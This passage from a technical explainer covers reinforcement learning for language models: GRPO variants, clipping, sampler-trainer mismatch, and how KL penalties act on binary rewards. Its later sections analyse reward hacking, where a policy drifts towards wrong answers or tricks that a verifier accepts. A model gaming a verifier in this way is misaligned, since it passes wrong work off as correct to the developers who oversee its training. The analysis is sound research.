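| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The changes were added one after another, so the gain measured for each may depend on the order. DeepSeek had reached 47% with GRPO on the same base model, so part of the 20-point improvement may only make up for a weak baseline. Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, and the DAPO paper reports that it reduced the number of training steps without significantly increasing training time. But in a small-scale test, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling did not improve accuracy and took about 25% more computation time.

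### Prompts on which every response fails

Dynamic sampling skips prompts that the policy never solves, so the policy learns nothing directly from them. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, tries to recover a signal from these prompts with a temporary adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model. Each training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the training code finds the groups in which all of them fail.
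2. The training code freezes the policy and trains the adapter for four steps on written solutions to those prompts.
3. The policy tries the prompts again with the adapter attached.
4. Successful responses replace failed ones in their groups, which now have unequal rewards.
5. GRPO updates the policy without the adapter, using a probability ratio that accounts for the adapter's role in sampling. The training code then discards the adapter.

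The method turned about 43% of the all-failed groups into groups with a signal. Ding trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with the adapter and five times without it, using DAPO's recipe but no dynamic sampling. Single-attempt accuracy was 1.3 to 4.7 points higher with the adapter on the four mathematics benchmarks. The gain averaged 3.8 points across tests that allowed 1, 4, 8 or 16 attempts. All runs had the same number of steps, but each step with the adapter needed extra sampling and training. Ding also compared each run's best results during training, which tend to overstate final performance.

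Other methods put a hint or the beginning of a solution in the prompt, but the policy may copy the answer. Penalising confident wrong answers takes less compute, but it only makes those answers less likely and gives the policy no correct solution to learn from.

### One ratio per token or one per response

Like PPO, GRPO weights each token's gradient by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. Averaged over many samples, these weights correct for the difference between the two policies. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that in GRPO they mostly add noise, because there is only one sampled token at each position. The paper reports that this noise accumulates over long responses and can make training collapse irreversibly. It argues that the ratio should apply to the whole response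 because the reward does.

Their algorithm, GSPO, uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios:

$$\bar{\rho}_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

Suppose a response with a positive advantage has four tokens with ratios 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. With the usual clipping, GRPO ignores the first token and weights the others by 0.9, 1.0 and 0.8. GSPO gives all four tokens the geometric mean of their ratios, which is $1.08^{1/4} = 1.019$. Ratios averaged over long responses stay much closer to 1, so Zheng and colleagues clip at 0.9997 and 1.0004. The ratio in this example exceeds the upper limit, so none of the response's tokens affects the update.

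Zheng and colleagues developed GSPO partly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed after each update, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained normally only if the team forced the new policy to reuse the old policy's experts when computing the ratios. GSPO didn't need this and learned faster with the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

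The argument from importance weights is less convincing than the results. The exact weight for the response in the example is 1.08, not 1.019, so GSPO doesn't apply the exact correction either. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B using GSPO's clipping, with and without the weights, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This suggests that GSPO works because of its clipping rather than its weighting.

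*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that GSPO's narrow limits can slow learning. Several methods look for a middle way:

- GMPO, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization*, introduced, also uses a geometric mean but clips each token separately, at 0.67 and 1.49. One extreme token then doesn't remove the whole response from the update. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 63.4%, compared with 59.3% for GRPO.
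- *HISPO* (2026) computes ratios for segments of a response.
- *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) changes the type of mean during training.

### The same advantage for every token

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, treat tokens less alike, the opposite of what GSPO does. They prove that a token can carry only a little information about the final reward if the policy was almost certain to choose it. To test where learning happens, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only some of its tokens, chosen by the sign of the advantage and by whether entropy at the token's position was above average.

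Training on the low-entropy tokens of successful responses took 5.5 times as many steps as training on the high-entropy ones to reach the same AIME accuracy. HAPO, a method from He and colleagues, therefore gives more weight to high-entropy tokens. They describe its results as competitive with those of similar methods, which is weaker than the experiment might suggest.

### Replacements for clipping

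MiniMax's CISPO caps the ratio but keeps the gradient. If a rare token's ratio reaches 5 and the cap is 2, the token still affects the update, with a weight of 2. Under PPO's clipping, the same token would have no effect if its advantage were positive.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises both approaches. A token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, although only about one percentage point of probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 19 points, but its ratio of 0.808 is within the usual limits. The paper's method, DPPO, instead limits how much the whole next-token distribution changes. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that DPPO still applies the same threshold at every position.

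Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *Or Else*, replace the abrupt stop with a squared loss whose gradient shrinks smoothly to zero as the token reaches its limit. They tested it with a 1-billion-parameter model, a learned reward model and groups of two responses. The new loss raised PPO's average final score from 0.195 to 0.500, but GRPO's fell from 0.488 to 0.457. Even with the smoother limit on each token, GRPO's policy as a whole still moved far from the one that had written the responses.

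### When sampling and training software disagree

Developers usually sample responses with a program optimised for fast generation, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. Even with identical weights, the two can assign different probabilities to the same token, because they do the arithmetic in different orders and round the results differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference was small, but the log-probabilities of some tokens differed by almost 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

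To isolate the effect, the researchers built a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, once with this sampler and once with vLLM. The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its AIME score fell from 0.293 to 0.067, while the run with the matching sampler reached 0.534.

The old probabilities in GRPO's ratio can be recomputed by the trainer or taken from the sampler, but both ways of handling the mismatch failed in the same study. When the trainer recomputed them, the ratio no longer used the probabilities that had produced the response, and the reward eventually collapsed to almost zero. When training used the sampler's probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4, compared with about 0.93 for the exact sampler. The researchers attribute this to updates that improve the trainer's version of the policy but not always the sampler's.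 In an early test, 17.3% of token probabilities had moved in the wrong direction after updates.

The ratio between the trainer's new policy and the sampler's old one has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sample}}} = \frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sample}}}.$$

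The first part measures how much the policy has changed since it generated the response, and the second measures the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. A common correction multiplies each token's gradient by the second part, up to a cap. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the trainer gives it 0.05, the exact weight is 5, but a cap of 2 reduces it to 2. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the cap reduces variance but introduces bias.

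Another correction drops tokens or responses with extreme ratios. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for dropping the whole response, because removing single tokens doesn't reduce the difference between the two policies. In the study with the exact sampler, a combination of existing corrections could closely track the exact run.

Reducing the mismatch itself is a more direct remedy. Khatri and colleagues did this by using 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer of both programs, which raised their projected pass rate for very long training from 0.52 to 0.61.

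### Stale data in asynchronous training

Some responses take much longer to write than others, so processors sit idle if training waits for a whole batch. Asynchronous systems sample and train at the same time, so the policy has often changed by the time they train on a response. This moves the first part of the ratio above further from 1.

Khatri and colleagues compared two ways of coordinating sampling and training. In one, a fixed policy writes a large batch of responses, which the trainer splits into several updates. The other, PipelineRL, sends new weights to the sampler after every update, even in the middle of a response. Both reached similar final performance, but PipelineRL used much less compute to get there. It worked best when the trainer could be up to eight updates ahead of the sampler, so training on slightly outdated responses seems to be worth the time it saves.

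### What controlled comparisons show

Khatri and colleagues' study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of it to compare recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They fitted a curve to the pass rate on held-out problems:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the compute used, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the pass rate's ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which half the gain has occurred, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. Fitting the curve to each recipe makes it possible to compare how fast recipes learn separately from how high their pass rates eventually get.

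Most choices, including how to normalise the advantages and which prompts to train on, mainly affected how fast the model learned, but the choice of loss changed the ceiling. GSPO and CISPO reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO's clipped loss, with CISPO slightly ahead late in training. CISPO uses token ratios, so Zheng and colleagues' principle that the ratio must match the reward cannot fully explain this result. The ratios in this study also included the mismatch between sampler and trainer, so some of DAPO's disadvantage may come from its sensitivity to that mismatch.

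Of the ways to average the loss, giving each prompt equal weight, as DAPO does, reached the highest performance ceiling. The combined recipe, ScaleRL, uses this averaging with CISPO, PipelineRL, 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer and batch-wide normalisation. It drops groups whose answers all receive the same reward, since they provide no learning signal, and doesn't replace them. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, ScaleRL's results closely followed the curve fitted to the first half of the run.

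### What recent open models use

Developers of open models have adopted different combinations of these changes. Alibaba used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models in 2025, and *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) uses it to keep mixture-of-experts training stable. Khatri and colleagues report that MiniMax-M1 uses CISPO and 32-bit arithmetic in the last layer, while Mistral's Magistral uses PipelineRL and batch-wide normalisation. *P1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for physics problems, describes a filter that compares the sampler's and trainer's probabilities over whole responses.

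*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) stays closer to the original GRPO. It no longer divides by the standard deviation but still divides by response length. It ignores responses with negative advantages if the current policy has moved too far from the policy that generated them, and it corrects the KL estimator. In training, the model reuses the experts chosen during sampling, which DeepSeek found crucial for stability. Training also excludes the same unlikely tokens that were excluded during sampling.

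## What does a KL penalty do to a policy trained on a binary reward?

With a KL penalty, training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. A single formula gives the optimal policy. When the reward is binary, we can also use it to work out how far the pass rate can rise and what happens to the share of accepted responses that are wrong.

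### The best policy under the penalty

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y) R(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $R(y) = \beta \log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it summed to 1. Dividing it by its sum $Z$ gives one:

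$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is zero if $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The probability of each response under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model times $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

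*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{R/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. With a reward of 1 or 0 and $\beta = 0.5$, acceptance by the verifier is evidence of strength $e^2$, or about 7.4 to 1. A smaller $\beta$ makes the evidence stronger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the update as modest when the penalty is strong, and as treating the reward as close to absolute truth when the penalty is weak.

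Korbak and colleagues introduce the penalty to solve a problem that exists even when the reward has no errors. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses and may produce a single text over and over. The penalty keeps the policy's responses varied.

### How far can the pass rate rise?

Suppose the verifier returns 1 or 0 and the reference model's pass rate on the prompt is $p$. Accepted responses have a total weight of $p\,e^{1/\beta}$ and rejected ones a total weight of $1-p$, so the optimal policy's pass rate is

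$$p^* = \frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta}}.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this is $0.739/1.639 = 0.45$. Under the penalty, the optimal policy's odds of acceptance are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the starting odds. The table shows the optimal pass rate for several starting points.

| $\beta$ | $p = 0.001$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
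| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.9996 | 0.99995 |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) inverts the formula to find the $\beta$ that produces a chosen pass rate. A target of 90% requires $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference model passes 10% of the time and $\beta = 0.45$ if it passes half the time. Because the same $\beta$ produces different pass rates for different models and prompts, Dymetman suggests that developers choose a target pass rate rather than a value of $\beta$.

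If the reward for acceptance is $\alpha$ instead of 1, the exponent becomes $\alpha/\beta$. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model was trained with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 0.05$, so the optimum multiplies the odds of acceptance by $e^{200}$, or about $7 \times 10^{86}$. Even a prompt that the reference model solves once in a billion attempts would have an optimal pass rate of almost exactly 1. At such settings, the penalty hardly limits the pass rate, which stays below 1 for other reasons, such as training never sampling a success.

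With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, which has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $\sigma$, so the exponent becomes $1/(\beta\sigma)$. If one round of GRPO fully maximised its objective, with very large groups and no clipping, the policy with $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ would reach a pass rate of 0.99 instead of 0.45. Mroueh shows that repeated rounds follow a recursion whose fixed points depend on the reference model's pass rate, and that a pass rate of 1 is almost always a fixed point.

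### Why the hack share stays the same

The factor $e^{1/\beta}/Z$ is the same for every accepted response, whether it is correct or not. Suppose the reference model has two correct answers to a prompt, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and many that it rejects:

| Response | Reference model | Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | Limit as $\beta \to 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, usual method | 0.06 | 0.271 | 0.6 |
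| Correct answer, rarer method | 0.02 | 0.090 | 0.2 |
| Accepted error | 0.02 | 0.090 | 0.2 |
| All rejected responses | 0.90 | 0.549 | 0 |

The hack share is one in five in every column. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states the general result. At the exact optimum, training changes the total probability of the accepted responses but not how that probability is divided among them, so each prompt keeps the reference model's hack share for every $\beta > 0$. GRPO's advantages also take only two values on a prompt, so the result holds for its exact optimum.

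The penalty therefore cannot make accepted errors less likely without also making correct answers less likely. In the example, raising $\beta$ from almost zero to 0.5 reduces the probability of the accepted error from 0.2 to 0.09 and that of a correct answer from 0.8 to 0.36. If too large a share of the reference model's accepted responses are errors, no value of $\beta$ will lower that share.

If the verifier never rejects correct answers, accuracy equals the pass rate multiplied by one minus the hack share, which is the fraction of passing answers that are wrong. The filter result implies that the hack share is constant at the exact optimum, so accuracy rises whenever the pass rate does. Reward hacking, in the sense of reward rising while accuracy falls, is therefore impossible at that optimum.

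This guarantee does not hold when the verifier has false negatives. Suppose 30% of the reference model's responses are correct, but the verifier accepts only 2% of all responses that are correct and another 8% that are wrong. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the pass rate rises from 10% to 100% while accuracy falls from 30% to 20%. The hack share of passing responses stays at 80% throughout.

The result also holds only prompt by prompt. Suppose the reference model passes an easy prompt 90% of the time with no hacks, and a hard prompt 10% of the time with a hack share of one half. The pooled hack share is then 5% of accepted responses. If both pass rates rise to 1, the pooled share becomes 25%, although neither prompt's hack share has changed, because the hard prompt now supplies half of the accepted responses instead of a tenth. In Li and colleagues' test environment, this effect alone would raise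 the pooled share by 5.7 percentage points. A rise in the pooled share therefore does not by itself show that training favours hacks over correct answers.

### The limit of a very weak penalty

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to accepted responses, which is the same distribution as sampling from the reference model until the verifier accepts a response. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues point out in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) that, of all policies whose responses always pass, this one has the smallest divergence from the reference model.

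Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), every policy that always passes earns the same reward, even one that always gives a wrong answer the verifier accepts. Which of these policies training reaches then depends on the algorithm and the starting point. In theory, even a tiny penalty breaks the tie in favour of the policy that keeps the reference model's mix of passing responses.

### Soft rewards change the hack share

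The filter result depends on all accepted responses having the same reward. If a correct answer scores $r_c$ and an error scores $r_e$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the error against the correct answer by

$$e^{(r_e - r_c)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model-based verifier scores a plain correct answer 0.8 and a longer, wrong one 0.9. The reference model produces the correct answer with probability 0.06 and the wrong one with probability 0.02. All its other responses score 0.

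| | Correct | High-scoring error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

At $\beta = 0.05$, the policy produces the error more often than the correct answer, but it is still right more often than the reference model. At $\beta = 0.02$, it is right less often than the reference model, although its average reward is higher. This is reward hacking, and a stronger penalty would have prevented it here.

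Even with a binary verifier, the total reward can favour one accepted response over another if it includes graded terms, such as a length penalty or a bonus for using the right language. If the wrong answers that the verifier accepts tend to be shorter than correct solutions, a length penalty raises their share of accepted responses, even at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

A soft reward can also lower the hack share, by the same formula, if the verifier gives correct answers higher scores than errors. A smaller $\beta$ then lowers it more. A binary reward avoids the risk but also loses this possible benefit.

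### The price of a hack

The penalty also puts a price on any particular kind of response. Let $H$ be a set of responses, such as all those that use a certain trick, and let $h$ be its total probability under the reference model. The cheapest way to move the whole policy onto $H$ is to keep the responses' relative probabilities and divide each by $h$. The log-ratio is then $\log(1/h)$ for every response the policy writes, so

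$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{1}{h}.$$

A trick that the reference model uses once in 10,000 responses has $h = 0.0001$ and a KL term of $\log 10{,}000 = 9.21$. With Tülu 3's $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty is 0.46, against a reward of 10. The penalty would cancel the whole reward if $\beta$ were about 1.09, or if the reference model's probability of using the trick were $e^{-200}$.

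The logarithm keeps prices low. A trick a thousand times as rare costs only 6.9 more, or 0.35 after multiplication by $\beta$.

This is consistent with the filter result, which predicts that a rare trick stays rare among accepted responses at the optimum. Suppose correct answers have a reference probability of 0.1 on the same prompt. At the optimum, only about 0.1% of accepted responses then use the trick. But after the KL penalty, a policy that always answers correctly scores $10 - 0.05 \log 10 = 9.88$, while one that always uses the trick scores 9.54, only 3.5% less. If training has drifted towards the trick, the KL term therefore provides little incentive to return to correct answers.

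The incentive weakens further as $\beta$ falls. Dymetman shows that the difference in the objective between any two policies that always pass shrinks to zero with $\beta$. Kruszewski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the gradient, where the reward term increasingly outweighs the term that preserves the reference model's distribution.

### When does a small divergence protect?

A policy can also use a trick only some of the time. If it does so with probability $q$, its divergence from the reference model is at least

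$$q \log \frac{q}{h} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-h}.$$

This is the formula Dymetman gives for the cost of a pass rate, applied to the trick instead of to all accepted responses. With $h = 0.0001$, a reward of 10 and $\beta = 0.05$, the prices are:

| Responses using the trick | Smallest KL divergence | Charge | Reward from the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 1 |
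| 50% | 3.9 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 100% | 9.2 | 0.46 | 10 |

The second column gives an upper bound. A policy with a divergence of at most 0.036 on this prompt cannot use the trick in more than 1% of its responses, however much reward the trick earns. The bound is less useful for common errors, because with the same divergence, an error that makes up 5% of the reference model's responses could rise to about 12%.

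A small KL divergence also limits how far accuracy can fall, whichever answers the verifier accepts. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a correct answer can change by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. A divergence of 0.02 allows a fall of at most 10 percentage points, but at a divergence of 2 the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the fall.

However, useful learning needs a larger divergence than these guarantees allow. Raising a pass rate from 10% to 90% takes a divergence of at least 1.76, even if every accepted response is correct. The same divergence would be enough to raise the trick's share of responses from 0.01% to 25%.

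Training code usually reports the divergence averaged over a batch of prompts, which weakens the guarantee again. Even a small average, such as 0.092, can come from a policy that always uses the trick on one prompt in 100 and matches the reference model on the others.

The bounds are most useful against responses that the reference model would almost never write. A string of random symbols that crashes the verifier and is accepted as a result might have a probability of $e^{-1000}$ under the reference model, so a policy that always produced it would incur a penalty of 50 at $\beta = 0.05$. The penalty is far smaller for a short, ordinary phrase that a model-based verifier wrongly accepts.

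### Heavy-tailed rewards

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) contains the best-known negative result about KL penalties, but the result concerns a reward that is the sum of a response's true value and an error, rather than a binary reward. The paper shows that if the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference model and almost no gain in true value.

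A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of values above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. For example, suppose the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$ under the reference model, for every $t$ above 1. A policy can raise its average reward by choosing extreme responses slightly more often:

- If it gives 1% of its probability to responses that score above 1,000, the average reward rises by about 15 and the divergence is 0.15.
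- If it gives 0.001% to responses that score above 1,000,000, the average again rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003.

With a heavy-tailed reward, the policy can achieve the same gain with less divergence by going further into the tail. It has to produce the extreme responses less often, and their rarity under the reference model increases the divergence only logarithmically. This doesn't work with a light tail, such as one in which the reward exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$. A gain of 10 then requires a divergence of about 10 however far into the tail the policy goes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a light-tailed reward, the gain in reward shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

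A binary reward has no tail, because no response can earn more than $\alpha$. A policy must therefore use a hack in at least 10% of its responses to gain $0.1\alpha$ from it. The table shows how much KL divergence that requires. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and this also applies to soft rewards between 0 and 1. It would not apply to a reward such as a program's speedup over a baseline, if a program could score in the millions by skipping the work.

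However, a bounded reward only prevents the policy from gaining a lot of reward while barely diverging from the reference model. In RLVR, a policy can shift entirely to a hack at a KL divergence of 9.21, with a penalty of less than 5% of the reward, so the KL penalty can fail even when the reward has no heavy tail.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true value grow without limit if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. This theorem does not apply to RLVR, because correctness has an upper limit and the verifier's errors depend on whether the answer is correct. The reward overstates a response's value only when the answer is wrong and its true value is therefore zero.

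To see which case applies to learned reward models, the researchers examined the scores that two such models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. The researchers also searched for token strings that one of the models would score highly. A policy that used the best string found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama 2-chat and raise its average reward by less than 0.03. The penalty works well against such a string because an ordinary language model is very unlikely to write it. But the researchers could not search all possible texts, so they do not rule out more damaging ones.

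### What if training misses the optimum?

The filter result assumes that the reference model gives every possible response some probability (full support). Language models satisfy this in principle because they assign a positive probability to every token. In practice, a correct answer with a probability of $10^{-30}$ will not appear in any group of sampled responses. If all the accepted responses sampled during training are wrong, the policy learns those wrong responses, even though the exact optimum would also raise the correct answer's probability.

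The result also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum at every prompt, but a neural network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three, which gives 27 possible responses. The verifier accepts the nine in which the first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot reproduce the reference model's mix of accepted sequences.

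At $\beta = 0.2$, training put 97% of the probability on three of the nine accepted sequences, whereas the reference model, restricted to accepted sequences, would have given about half its probability to the other six. At $\beta = 0.1$, training put 97% on one accepted sequence. If that sequence had been an accepted error, the hack share would have risen to almost 1. A policy that conditions on both earlier tokens can represent the optimum, but training still collapsed when the penalty was weak.

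Ordinary gradient steps do not preserve the mix of accepted responses either. Li and colleagues show that, even with separate parameters for each prompt, the plain policy gradient favours whichever accepted response is already more probable. When prompts share parameters, as they do in language models, an update on one prompt also changes the responses to others. In their experiments, this sharing could push the share of hacks above or below its level in the reference model.

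## How is the KL penalty computed, and does the formula matter?

Training code estimates the KL divergence by applying a formula to each token of the sampled responses. Most code uses one of two formulas, K1 or K3, in either the reward or the loss. The choice of formula and placement matters a great deal. K1 in the reward gives the penalty analysed in the previous section, and K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, gives a related one. K1 in the loss gives no penalty on average, and K3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference model.

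### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, too many for any computer to add up. But the divergence is also an average over the policy's own responses, so training code can estimate it from a sample. The quantity averaged is the log-ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This is the sum of the log-ratios of the response's tokens, so the code can compute it token by token.

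Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a post on his website, compared several ways of doing this. As in GRPO's KL term, let $u$ be the sampled token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimators are

$$\text{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \text{K2} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \log u.$$

Suppose the next token has three options:

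| Token | Policy | Reference model | $u$ | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | −1.39 | 1.61 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.875 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Average under the policy | | | 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

K1 is negative for B, so a small sample can give a negative estimate of the KL divergence, which is never negative. K3 fixes this by adding $u - 1$ to K1, which makes every estimate nonnegative. The mean stays the same because $u$ averages 1 under the policy. In this example, K3 also reduces the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.46. K2 averages 0.22 here, so it is biased.

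*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a less noisy estimator that computes the exact divergence over the next token at each position of a sampled response. In the example, it would give 0.26 every time. The text before each position is still sampled.

### An unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, not just its value. Let $k(y)$ be any estimator whose average under the policy is the KL divergence. The policy's parameters affect that average in two ways, by changing which responses the policy samples and by changing the value of $k$ for each response. The product rule gives one term for each:

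$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta k(y)\big].$$

Subtracting $\beta k$ from the reward treats $k$ as a fixed number, so the policy gradient includes only the first term. Putting $\beta k$ in the loss differentiates $k$ directly but cannot differentiate through the sampling, so the gradient includes only the second term. Either placement is correct only if the missing term is zero.

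For K1, the second term is zero. The reference model is fixed, so $\nabla \text{K1} = \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which averages to zero for the same reason that a baseline does not bias the policy gradient. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the exact gradient, while adding it to the loss gives no penalty on average.

K1 in the loss still affects individual updates, because it has the same effect as subtracting $\beta$ from every token's advantage. If the advantages lie between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 1$, no sampled response gets a positive weight, and training depends on many downward pushes on probabilities cancelling out. An experiment that finds no benefit from K1 in the loss is therefore not evidence against KL penalties.

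For K3 in the loss, the derivative is $(1-u)\nabla \log \pi_\theta$. The 1 contributes nothing on average, which leaves

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[u\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

The gradient of GRPO's penalty is the gradient of the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. Most papers call the intended divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the reverse KL and the swapped one the forward KL. GRPO's penalty thus estimates the reverse KL, but its gradient is that of the forward KL.

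Putting K3 in the reward supplies the other term of the gradient, which is the gradient of the reverse KL minus the forward KL. This penalises the reverse KL but rewards the forward KL. When the policy is close to the reference model, the two divergences are almost equal, so the penalty nearly vanishes.

The three-token example shows the consequences. The table gives the average push on each token's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, with $\beta = 1$:

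| Configuration | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (exact) | −0.22 | +0.16 | +0.05 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.25 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| K3 in the reward | +0.03 | −0.14 | +0.10 |

The policy produces B too rarely, with probability 0.1 instead of 0.4. Using K1 in the reward gives B a bonus of 1.39, so training makes B more common. Using K3 gives B a penalty of 1.61, the largest of the three, so training makes B even rarer. A small step in the direction of the last row increases the KL divergence.

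K2 in the loss gives the right gradient at each token even though its value is biased, because its derivative is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$.

A token also affects how far the policy diverges later in the response, but a loss computed separately at each token ignores this. If three tokens have log-ratios of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, K2 in the loss weights their gradients by those numbers. The full gradient weights each token by the sum from that token onwards, which gives 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6. A penalty in the reward can include the later terms, as it does in PPO.

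### When does the direction matter?

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derived these results for K1, K2 and K3 in the loss, and they regard the common implementations as bugs. In a test with 100 possible responses and random rewards, using K3 in the loss led to a different policy from the one that maximises the intended objective, even with larger samples.

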